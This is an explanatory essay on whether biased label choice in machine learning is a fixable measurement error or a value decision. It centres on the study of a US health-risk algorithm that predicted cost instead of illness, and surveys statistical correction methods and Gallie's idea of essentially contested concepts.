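# Is biased label choice a fixable measurement error or a value decision?

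## How did predicting cost instead of illness produce biased care?

Some machine-learning systems learn from past cases, each with a recorded answer called the label, and then predict the label for new cases. The label often stands in for something harder to record. Hospitals have exact records of what they spent on a patient but only partial records of how ill the patient was, and police forces can count arrests more easily than crimes. Label bias is a systematic difference between the label and what people wanted to predict, when that difference varies between groups or cases. Any system that learns from examples can have this fault, and one that does can predict its label accurately for everyone and still serve one group badly.

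Some people who study label bias take the measurement view, that it is an error which better proxies, correction and validation can remove. Others take the normative view, that choosing what to predict means ranking contested goods, so measurement alone can't settle the choice. The disagreement extends beyond hospitals and police forces to AI chatbots, which companies train on human feedback, meaning people's ratings or comparisons of the chatbot's outputs. These ratings are also labels, because they stand in for whatever makes an answer good. The same methods might correct label bias in every country if it is a measurement error, but if it comes from a ranking of goods, someone has to choose the ranking, and the result is harder to call neutral between cultures.

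Both sides argue from the same case, a piece of software that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care.

### What the software predicted

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help in co-ordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive and places are scarce, so health systems rely on software that scores patients by their expected need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had its scores for patients at a large academic hospital, and also its input data and the objective it optimised, which outsiders rarely get to see. The article does not name the manufacturer, but the US senator Ron Wyden (2024) later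 identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

The construct is the thing one cares about but cannot record directly, in this case health need. The target is the construct stated precisely enough to act on, perhaps "how much chronic illness will this patient have to manage next year?" The label is the recorded value from which the software learned, here the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was therefore a proxy, a label that stands in for a target it does not equal. Authors use these words differently. *Against Predictive Optimization* calls the label the "target variable", while *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, calls the target the "ideal target" and the label the "actual target".

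The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict each patient's spending the next year. It did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. Primary-care doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

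### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all of them insured, over the years 2013 to 2015. Their test was calibration. A risk score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

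The equation roughly held when Y was spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the software only against spending, the label it was built to predict, would therefore have passed it.

The equation did not hold when Y was illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The team also checked laboratory results and vital signs, because a count of diagnoses might mislead. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the differences in blood pressure and blood sugar alone correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

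Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, which connects the two results. The gap was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Raw averages don't show this gap, because Black patients in the sample had more illness to treat, which raised their average cost above that of White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) despite the lower spending at the same level of illness.

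A simplified calculation makes the mechanism plain. Suppose that, at any given score, a White patient with H chronic conditions costs on average a + bH dollars next year, and a Black patient with the same H costs a + bH − d, where d is the shortfall. If the score is calibrated for cost, the two groups' average costs at that score are equal:

a + bH(White) = a + bH(Black) − d

and so

H(Black) − H(White) = d / b

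The hidden gap in illness equals the shortfall in spending, d, divided by the cost of one more condition, so it exists whenever d is above zero. More data or a better model would not shrink the gap, because predicting cost more accurately only reproduces the shortfall more accurately. The researchers write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

The shortfall in spending on Black patients has several likely causes. Poorer patients face obstacles such as transport, work and child care even when they have insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients have reason to trust the health system less. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The mix of spending on Black patients also differed, with less on inpatient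 surgery and specialist visits and more on emergency care and dialysis.

### What happened when the label changed

To find out how much of the bias came from the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, again without race as an input, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. The table covers the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. It shows what share of each outcome they accounted for and how many of them were Black.

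| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Every model did best on the outcome it was trained on, but none did badly on the others. On the three measures of predictive performance, the best and worst models were never more than 4.4 percentage points apart, while the share of Black patients in the top group varied by 12.6 points. A developer comparing the models on predictive performance would have seen modest differences and might have chosen one for convenience, even though that choice could nearly double the number of Black patients in the top group.

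Obermeyer and colleagues also report that the share of Black patients above the automatic threshold would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if the disparity disappeared. This much larger figure comes from a simulation in which nobody trained a new model, though people often attach it to this experiment. The researchers started from the commercial software's ranking. They compared the number of chronic conditions in a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if he or she was sicker. They repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

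The simulation therefore used knowledge of patients' realised health, which no predictor has at the time of prediction. The swaps also ran in one direction, so a sick White patient below the threshold could not move above it. The 46.5% measures how large the disparity was, not the result to expect from a better label or even from a perfect ranking by illness. In the actual experiment, relabelling raised the share from 14.1% to 26.7%. (The starting points differ because the 17.7% comes from the commercial product and the 14.1% from the researchers' own cost model.) The two results still get mixed up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, presents the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% as the effect of relabelling from cost to illness.

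*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison and supports the direction of the experiment's result. It pairs two models that differ only in their label, and switching from cost to health changed the racial gap in prediction error by about half a chronic condition (0.47, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.58). The cost model also overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that the 2019 study had not looked for and that the health model did not show. A label can evidently be biased along several lines at once, so an audit by race alone will miss the others.

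Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but their review did little to correct the software's bias compared with what a different label would have done. The patients who entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the article reports no statistically significant difference between the two (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

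### The manufacturer's revision

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which reran it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the bias there too. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried a repair together. They kept the sample, the inputs and the training process, but replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, or 84%. (A summary by Chicago Booth, Mullainathan's business school, gives 86%, but the two counts yield 84%.) Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable", and that the repair requires better labels but no new statistical technique.

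The 84% reduction is strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the disparity, since little else changed. It is weaker evidence that the problem was solved, because the figure came from the manufacturer's data and covered one measure of bias, and the improved version was still only planned for a future release at the time of publication. The new index also still included cost. Somebody had to decide how much a dollar of expected spending should count relative to a chronic condition, and the article gives neither the weights nor a reason for them. The reduction shows how far the new scores moved towards equal illness at equal scores, but not whether the remaining weight on cost was a leftover flaw or something the programme's managers wanted.

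### Was cost a bad measurement or a different goal?

The researchers' writings support both answers. In the 2019 article, they define label choice bias as the distance between "some unobserved optimal prediction" and the prediction of a model trained on an observed label. This describes a measurement error, in which a right answer exists but can't be observed directly, and the label differs from it. But one page earlier, they write that health is holistic and multidimensional, with "no single, precise way to measure it". If several measures of health are defensible, there may be several optimal predictions, and the size of the bias depends on which one is chosen.

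The researchers' formal test uses two models trained on different labels. It selects a high-risk group of similar size with each model and compares the proportion of Black patients in the two groups. A difference proves that the choice of label matters, but not which label is closer to the optimum, because the test doesn't include the optimum. In practice, the researchers used the count of chronic conditions as a reference standard, a more trusted measurement against which to check a label. They had good reasons to trust it more than cost, but the *Playbook* concedes that it is biased too, because patients have to reach a doctor to be diagnosed, and the obstacles that lower spending on Black patients can also keep their illnesses from being recorded.

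An extended abstract of the same project, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for 70 Million People* (2019), published nine months before the article, comes much closer to the view that label choice is a value decision. It identifies the software's objective as the root cause and states that the bias arises "from the choice of labels, not their measurement". According to the abstract, insurers and hospitals have a different objective from society's. They cared about cost and the software predicted it well, so from their point of view nothing had gone wrong.

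Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, note that some developers predict cost as a stand-in for health need, while others want to find expensive patients to reduce spending. For the second group, cost is the actual target. Even the *Science* article calls the manufacturer's choice reasonable, because the programme existed at least partly to save money. But it adds that these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, so a manager who cared only about savings would still do better to predict avoidable cost. Although this argument doesn't depend on a view about justice, following it would only partly correct the bias. The avoidable-cost model selected a group that was 21.0% Black, compared with 26.7% for the illness model.

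By 2021 the wording had shifted back towards error. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, warn that algorithms trained on "mismeasured proxy variables" can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. A table in the *Playbook*, credited to that paper, lists other tools, each with its ideal target and the distorted substitute used instead. Emergency departments rank arriving patients partly by the resources they will probably use, although the purpose is to find those who need immediate attention. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by what they see on an X-ray, and miss causes of pain that affect underserved patients.

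Yet the *Playbook* also states the opposing idea most plainly. It says that an algorithm's ideal target "embodies our value system", and no routine check on the data will reveal that the software is predicting the wrong thing, so someone has to say what the right thing is. When Obermeyer and colleagues studied emergency triage, they first asked a group of doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then turned the list into variables they could count. The two halves of the guide are compatible if the work divides into a value judgement at the start and ordinary measurement after that. Much of the dispute between the two views is about whether it divides so cleanly.

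Later authors have tended to take up one half or the other. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats medical need as the true outcome and spending as a proxy for it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* goes further and proposes a statistic, computed from the data, that could guide the choice between the three labels in advance. Among high-risk patients, the statistic differed between Black and White patients under both cost labels but not under chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients it differed under all three labels, so the statistic favours chronic conditions only for high-risk patients. Using it also assumes that a label is better when the Black and White patients it selects resemble each other, which is a sensible criterion, but someone has to choose it.

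*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues the opposite. It claims that the software would have passed a conventional test of construct validity, which checks whether a measurement captures what it is said to capture, and that the real fault of using cost was ethical, because cost is not an adequate stand-in for need where access to care is unequal. This claim is too strong. Cost would pass a test that took use of health care as the construct, but it fails one that takes illness as the construct and compares groups. Such a comparison exposed the bias in 2019. The argument is still right to the extent that someone had to choose illness over use as the construct before the test could be run.

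The strongest argument for the measurement view starts from the programme's purpose, which was to help people with complex illnesses. Spending mismeasured illness, and researchers knew the direction of the error and could calculate its size. Health may have no single measure, but cost was clearly a wrong one, because diagnoses, blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function all showed the same bias. Changing only the label removed most of that bias, and statistical correction may reduce the rest. People can make this repair while still disagreeing about exactly what health means.

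On the normative view, the data showed a gap between spending and illness, but people had to decide that the programme should follow illness. If they had wanted only to find the most expensive patients, the same data would have shown the software working well. Calling cost an error therefore presupposes a judgement about who should get scarce places first. Even after people agree to prioritise health, they must choose among several defensible labels that pick out different patients, and the sickest are not always those whom extra care would help most.

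## How can label bias be corrected as a measurement error?

The hospital researchers could correct the problem unusually easily because their records also held a better label to train on. Developers often have only the biased label. On the measurement view, they can still make progress by working out how the label is wrong and reversing the error. Social scientists have long used this approach to study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class.

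### Random and systematic error

The method starts by splitting the label into two parts:

label = target + error

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the equation with height. If someone measures a person many times with a ruler, the high and low readings cancel out, and the average approaches the true height. Heights reported on dating websites have a different kind of error. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging over any number of profiles doesn't remove this error, which remains larger for men.

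The same distinction matters for a predictive model. Given enough data, a model trained on a label learns the average label for people with characteristics x:

E[label | x] = E[target | x] + E[error | x]

If the average error is the same for everyone, the last term is a constant, so all the scores shift by the same amount and the ranking of patients stays correct. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the error is independent of everything known about the patient, giving the model more information never worsens its predictions of the target. The model does need more data to average out random error.

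If the label's average error depends on the inputs x, the model learns that error along with the target. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) show in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* that, in linear regression, this increases the model's error on the true outcome by an amount that more data won't remove.

Yes-or-no labels behave a little differently, because a wrong "yes" can only happen to someone whose true answer is "no", but the lesson is similar. If the label is wrong equally often for everyone, recorded rates move towards 50% and patients' ranking stays the same. But when errors are concentrated in one group, even a few can do harm. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping a small proportion of the disadvantaged group's labels widened the gap in true positive rates, the share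 of real cases that a model finds. Even relatively weak label bias could make that group better off if developers left its members out of the training data completely.

### Two groups with the same need

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 (20%) have high need. The label correctly identifies 90% of the high-need patients in A but only 60% in B, perhaps because people in B see doctors less often. In both groups, it wrongly flags 5% of the patients who don't have high need.

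| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-need patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Other patients flagged | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Recorded rate of high need | 22% | 16% |

Anyone who looked only at the recorded rates would think that A was the sicker group. Call the true rate p, the detection rate d, the false-positive rate f and the recorded rate r. Then

r = d·p + f·(1 − p)

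and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

For A this is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%. For B it is (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 20%. The formula recovers the true rate for both groups.

The correction only works because the example gives d and f, which a hospital's records don't contain. Suppose an analyst assumes that the label works as well in B as in A, with a detection rate of 90%. B's true rate would then be 0.11 / 0.85, or about 13%, and nothing in the records would contradict it. A million more records would make the 16% more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between 13% and 20%. The correction needs a reference standard or an assumption from outside the data. For example, the hospital could fully examine 1,000 patients from B and see how many of those with high need have the label. It would have to choose them at random, because the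 label is most likely to detect high need in patients who already come to the clinic.

The formula also works for individual scores. If r is a model's predicted chance that a patient will be flagged, then p is the chance that the patient has high need, as long as d and f are the same for all patients in the group.

Developers who worry about bias often add a fairness constraint to training instead, such as equal error rates in both groups. This doesn't solve the problem if they calculate the error rates from the biased label. In the example, a model that reproduced the label exactly would appear to make no errors in either group, yet it would miss 80 high-need patients in B and 20 in A. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) shows that constraints on error rates can even increase discrimination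 when the outcome is mismeasured. In a lending simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), equal approval rates was the only constraint that removed the disparities, and it worked only because the simulated bias was a uniform shift.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found the same problem in a synthetic version of the hospital data. A model that predicted cost without race as an input was somewhat miscalibrated for cost. Adding race mostly fixed that but widened the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score.

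### Testing a label before using it

Someone has to notice that a label is wrong before correcting it. Jacobs and Wallach suggest checking its reliability and validity, which roughly correspond to the two kinds of error. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree, so poor reliability is a sign of random error. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure is valid if it captures the right thing. A label can be highly reliable and still invalid, as is roughly the case with medical costs.

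Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, one of which concerns the consequences of using the measurement. Three of the others are enough to show what is wrong with cost as a measure of need.

- Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Cost falls short because it reflects access to care as well as health. A developer could have worked this out without any data.
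- Discriminant validity fails when a measure tracks something that it shouldn't. Only about 18% of the patients whom the hospital software selected were Black, although racial disparities in American health would lead one to expect a high share.
- Predictive validity is the extent to which a measure predicts related facts that played no part in building it. The hospital study's comparison of illness at equal scores was a test of this kind, and cost failed it.

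Another of their tests, convergent validity, compares a measure with other measures of the same construct. It can mislead when those measures share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a criminal risk score based on arrests would probably agree with other scores based on arrests. The three tests above also require outside knowledge. Judging whether 18% is too low requires some idea of how illness differs by race, and testing predictive validity requires health data.

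In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues turn this kind of checking into a four-step routine for health organisations. As the trade publication Medical Device Network summarises it, an organisation lists its algorithms, screens them for bias, adjusts them or scraps the ones it can't fix, and sets up structures to prevent the problem from recurring. The screening step compares each algorithm's scores with its ideal target, group by group. An article from the Washington think tank Brookings recommends the same test to regulators and adds that an auditor needs only the scores, so manufacturers can keep their trade secrets. However, the auditor also needs some record of the ideal target.

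### Combining several imperfect labels

A single label leaves too many unknowns to solve for, but several labels for the same condition can provide enough equations. With three yes-or-no labels, each patient shows one of eight patterns. The frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers, since the eighth follows from the rest. There are also seven unknowns: the true rate of the condition, plus a detection rate and a false-positive rate for each label. An analyst can solve for all of them without a reference standard, as long as each label is better than chance and the labels' errors are independent. Two labels would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

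*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more imperfect labels in a similar way, for researchers analysing data that people or language models have annotated. The paper warns that ignoring annotation errors can bias a study's conclusions even when over 90% of the labels are right. Researchers can get the extra labels cheaply by using several language models, but models trained on much the same text are unlikely to make independent errors. If they tend to make the same mistakes, simple versions of the method will treat those mistakes as correct labels.

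In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (2021), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues applied a related method to the data that the hospital researchers had released. They treated true health as a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observes. They used eight recorded measures as imperfect indicators of it: chronic conditions, blood pressure, diabetes severity, anaemia, kidney failure, cholesterol, total cost and avoidable cost.

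1. They split the patients into two halves.
2. On one half, they estimated how latent health depends on race and the previous year's records, and how strongly each measure reflects it.
3. On the other half, they predicted latent health with race set to the same value for everyone, so that two patients with identical records would get identical scores.
4. They then compared the chronic conditions of Black and White patients with the same score.

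When the score predicted cost, White patients had 0.963 fewer chronic conditions than Black patients with the same score. Holding race constant in the cost model reduced the gap to 0.577. Using the latent health score reduced it to 0.051, and the 95% interval included zero.

This is a large improvement, but the test is less independent than it looks, because chronic conditions were one of the eight measures behind the latent score. The team also tested for measurement invariance, the property that a test measures the same construct in the same way in different groups. Cost failed, since White patients' care cost 21.9% more than that of Black patients with the same latent health. The count of chronic conditions failed clearly too. If race affects how many conditions doctors record for equally healthy people, then equal counts at equal scores don't prove equal health. (The direction of this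 effect is unclear, because the article's text and the caption of its table read the sign in opposite ways.)

An error common to all eight measures would be even harder to find. If Black patients get fewer appointments, their recorded diagnoses, test results and spending may all understate their illness, and the model could overestimate their health as a result. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) recovers the true outcome from a biased measurement using extra proxies, and explicitly requires that the source of the bias not affect them. Blood samples from a random selection of people might meet this requirement, but diagnoses made at appointments would not.

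*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tries to diagnose label bias without any true labels. Its labels mark out regions of images, and it estimates from the data whether the errors for a subgroup lean in one direction. A hospital could use this estimate to choose which labels to re-examine, but it would still need trusted labels to confirm the bias.

### Leaving out misleading information

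Developers can sometimes reduce the effect of label bias by giving a model less information. Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors explain why, using the example of arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. He will probably also offend less in future, yet he is more likely to be arrested again because of where he lives. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

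The general rule concerns a feature Z, other features X, a true outcome Y and a label Y′. If

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

then the developer should leave Z out. In words, among people who are alike in other respects, the feature goes up with the label and down with the target, or the reverse. The proof covers models whose predictions are linear in Z.

The researchers tested the rule on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so they had to simulate reoffending. The model that left out neighbourhood did better when they assumed that otherwise similar people from heavily policed areas offended less, and worse when they assumed such people offended sufficiently more. The researchers could estimate the sign of neighbourhood's correlation with arrests from the data, but they had to assume the sign of its correlation with crime.

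They checked the result in the synthetic hospital data, where need is recorded, by training two models to predict cost. One used 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. A hospital with only cost as a label could have made this change without new data, though it would have had to guess that it would help.

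### Modelling how the label goes wrong

Leaving out a feature also discards its information about the target. Mikhaeil and colleagues prefer to keep the feature and model the error. In a Bayesian measurement model, the analyst specifies how the hidden outcome produces the label and gives a prior, a range of plausible values, for each quantity that the data can't determine.

Their main example is diabetes. They cite research showing that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. The detection rates in the earlier formula are therefore 71% and 84%. They also assume that there are no false positives. In their model, each person has a hidden level of severity. People above one threshold have diabetes, and people above a higher threshold have also been diagnosed. The second threshold is higher for the uninsured, who tend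 to be diagnosed only when their symptoms are worse.

The team fitted the model only to diagnoses from a national health survey, then checked its predictions against the survey's blood sugar tests. Ordinary models underestimated the risk of diabetes whether or not they used insurance status, though leaving it out helped. The measurement model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests. But the team couldn't estimate the thresholds from diagnoses alone, so it set them using published research on undiagnosed diabetes. That research relied on blood tests to find that 29% and 16% were undiagnosed, so the model still depended on the reference standard through its prior.

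When outside knowledge is weaker, the analyst can use a wider range of detection rates and report how much the answer changes. In the two-group example, an analyst who knew only that the detection rate in B was between 50% and 90% would conclude that the true rate in B was between 13% and 24%. A range is less satisfying than a single figure, but it keeps the assumption about detection visible.

Because the correction uses group membership, it may also conflict with the American legal doctrine against disparate treatment when the group is a race or another protected class. Mikhaeil and colleagues say there is no general solution.

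### When treatment changes the outcome

The methods so far ignore that people act on predictions. Patients in a care programme see more nurses and doctors, which may improve their health and raise their recorded costs. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the hospital data and found that cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of low-need patients overall, but for 64% of those in the programme. It missed 38% of high-need patients overall and 13% of those in the programme. Closer supervision could explain these differences, though some of the gap may arise because the programme selected patients partly by predicted cost.

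Their correction estimates d and f separately for treated and untreated patients, using "anchors", which are patients whose true status is known. If a precise test shows that a patient certainly doesn't have the condition, the model's predicted chance of a positive label for that patient equals f. For a patient who certainly has it, the predicted chance equals d. If the condition's prevalence is known, it can replace one of these two kinds of anchor.

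The method then reweights the patients, so that those who received a treatment resemble the whole population, and changes the loss, the penalty that the model receives for a wrong prediction. If ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the penalties when the true answer is yes or no, the new penalties are

- for a positive label: [(1 − f)·ℓ(1) − (1 − d)·ℓ(0)] / (d − f)
- for a negative label: [d·ℓ(0) − f·ℓ(1)] / (d − f)

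These corrected penalties equal, on average over the label's mistakes, the penalties that the true outcomes would have given. The denominator is the same as in the two-group formula, so the correction becomes unstable when the label flags real cases at a rate barely higher than the rate at which it flags non-cases.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known outcomes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for untreated people. All four models account for treatment.

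| Label's error rates (false positives / missed cases) | Label not corrected | Corrected with estimated rates | Corrected with known rates | Trained on true outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% / 40% | 51.4 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| 10% / 30% | 68.2 | 66.0 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| 20% / 20% | 75.1 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% / 10% | 67.8 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| 40% / 0% | 61.9 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 76.9 |

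With known error rates, the corrected model came within about five points of the model trained on the true labels in every row. With estimated rates, correction helped a lot when the label only missed cases, but it did harm when missed cases and false positives were balanced. The anchors in this simulation were exactly right, so the losses came only from estimation. Real anchors will be less exact.

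The team also tested the method on data from two real programmes, an Oregon lottery for public health insurance and a job-training scheme. When the label error rates were known, the method estimated the programmes' effects about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. But the team had added the label errors themselves, so these results don't show how well the method works with errors that arise naturally.

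### Where the reference standard comes from

All of these corrections rely on something other than the biased label, whether a blood test, an anchor, a set of independent proxies or an assumption about a sign. Mhasawade and colleagues say that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy to identify a biased one, and that it is unclear what to do when there is none. In their experiment, they treated the number of chronic conditions as the unbiased proxy for health, but Boeschoten and colleagues found that this number depends on race even among people with the same estimated health.

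A reference standard may therefore need to be checked against another one. For diabetes, researchers can check against a blood test and stop there. For health need in general, they can compare diagnoses with laboratory results and vital signs, as the hospital team did, and become more confident the more these agree.

For crime, there is little data on true behaviour to compare arrests with. Mikhaeil and colleagues simulated arrests and offending, and their measurement model did almost as well as one trained on true behaviour when its priors were centred on the true values. When they gave the model the wrong relationship between policing and crime, its predictions were again biased by neighbourhood. They write that predicting crime from arrests "is always skewed by our prior assumptions about crime". Surveys in which people report their own offences are another proxy, but the true crime rate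 remains unknown.

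## Why might choosing a target always rank contested goods?

Even if a hospital had a perfect reference standard and knew exactly how each patient would fare with and without extra care, it would still have to decide whom to help first. People who hold the normative view think this kind of decision remains no matter how good the measurements become.

### An example with no measurement error

Three patients are waiting for one open place in a care programme. The hospital knows all the figures in the table exactly.

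| Patient | Healthy months the patient will lose without the programme | Months of that loss the programme prevents | Money the programme saves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 | $2,000 |
| B | 6 | 3 | $1,000 |
| C | 4 | 2 | $9,000 |

A gets the place if it goes to the patient with the greatest need, B if it goes to the patient who benefits most, and C if the aim is to save money. Nobody has mismeasured anything, so an audit or a larger sample wouldn't make the three answers agree.

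The managers might try to combine the goods into one score by valuing a healthy month at v dollars and adding the savings. A then scores v + 2,000, B scores 3v + 1,000 and C scores 2v + 9,000. C wins if v is below $8,000, and B wins if it is above. A can't win at any positive value of v, because the formula counts the months a patient gains but leaves out how ill that patient is.

Managers who think a month matters more to someone who is worse off could multiply each patient's gain in months by the number of months that patient stands to lose, raised to some power k. With k = 2, B beats A by 108 to 100, but with k = 3, A beats B by 1,000 to 648. Who gets the place therefore depends on the value of k, which isn't in any medical record.

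A lottery doesn't avoid ranking these goods either. *Against Predictive Optimization* recommends considering partial lotteries, which draw at random among people who meet a minimum standard, partly because many social outcomes can't be predicted well. Here the outcomes are known, so drawing lots would put equal chances ahead of need, benefit and savings.

The health systems in the hospital study faced the same choice. They wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, but as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, doing so directly requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient, which is a hard causal problem. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. If that is true, ranking patients by need or by benefit gives the same order, and nobody has to choose between the two. The assumption is false in the example, where A has the greatest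 need and benefits least.

Replacing cost with illness improved the software's estimate of need but did not remove this assumption. The researchers write that any of their three labels "could be justified as a measure of patients' likely benefit", although the labels selected quite different groups.

The assumption that the neediest patients benefit most is factual, so a trial could test it. If it were true, the managers wouldn't have to choose between need and benefit, because both would favor the same patients. If it were false, the managers would learn from the trial that choosing A over B means losing two healthy months, but they would still have to decide whether to accept that loss.

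### The argument in steps

The example suggests a general argument:

1. A system needs one target, stated precisely enough to put cases in order.
2. When two defensible targets put cases in different orders, choosing between them puts some goods ahead of others.
3. For every construct that people might want a system to predict or pursue, some defensible targets order cases differently, and informed people disagree about which goods should come first.
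4. Measurements can show how each case scores on each target, but measurements alone can't show which goods should come first.
5. Therefore, choosing a target always ranks contested goods, and measurement alone can't settle the choice.

The "always" in the conclusion depends on the word "every" in premise 3. If the premise used "some" instead, the conclusion would be only that choosing a target sometimes ranks contested goods, which few supporters of the measurement view would deny.

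The other premises are easier to accept. A developer could try to avoid premise 1 by giving doctors three separate scores and no overall ranking, but then the doctors would have to rank the goods themselves, one patient at a time. Premise 4 is plausible as long as it includes the word "alone", because facts do matter to the choice.

One example can't establish a premise about every construct. Establishing it would require a general reason to expect people to keep disagreeing once they agree on the facts. The best-known attempt to give such a reason is seventy years old.

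### Concepts that people can't stop disputing

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, calls a concept essentially contested when using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use. He starts with two arguments about a picture. People who disagree about whether it is painted in oils or tempera agree on what the words mean and only have to find out about the paint. But people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may know all the same facts and still differ over what counts as art.

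He illustrates this with an imaginary championship, without points or judges, in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others rely on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" and mean that it plays the game best. They have all watched the same matches, but they weigh the parts of good bowling differently.

Gallie sets seven conditions for such a concept:

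1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can put the parts in different orders of importance without contradicting themselves.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an original example whose authority they accept.
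7. Their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or develop whatever was good in that example.

The last two conditions are meant to exclude cases where people use one word for two different things and could stop arguing if they noticed. Gallie applies the conditions to art, democracy, social justice and religious adherence, and admits that none of these examples fits them perfectly.

Social justice is the closest of Gallie's examples to the care programme. He finds two rival descriptions of it in everyday use, one that people should receive what they merit and the other that society should secure the necessities of a worthwhile life for everyone who co-operates. Sharing out scarce care is a question of justice, so a target for the programme may be disputed in the same way, even though neither description is the same as need, benefit or savings.

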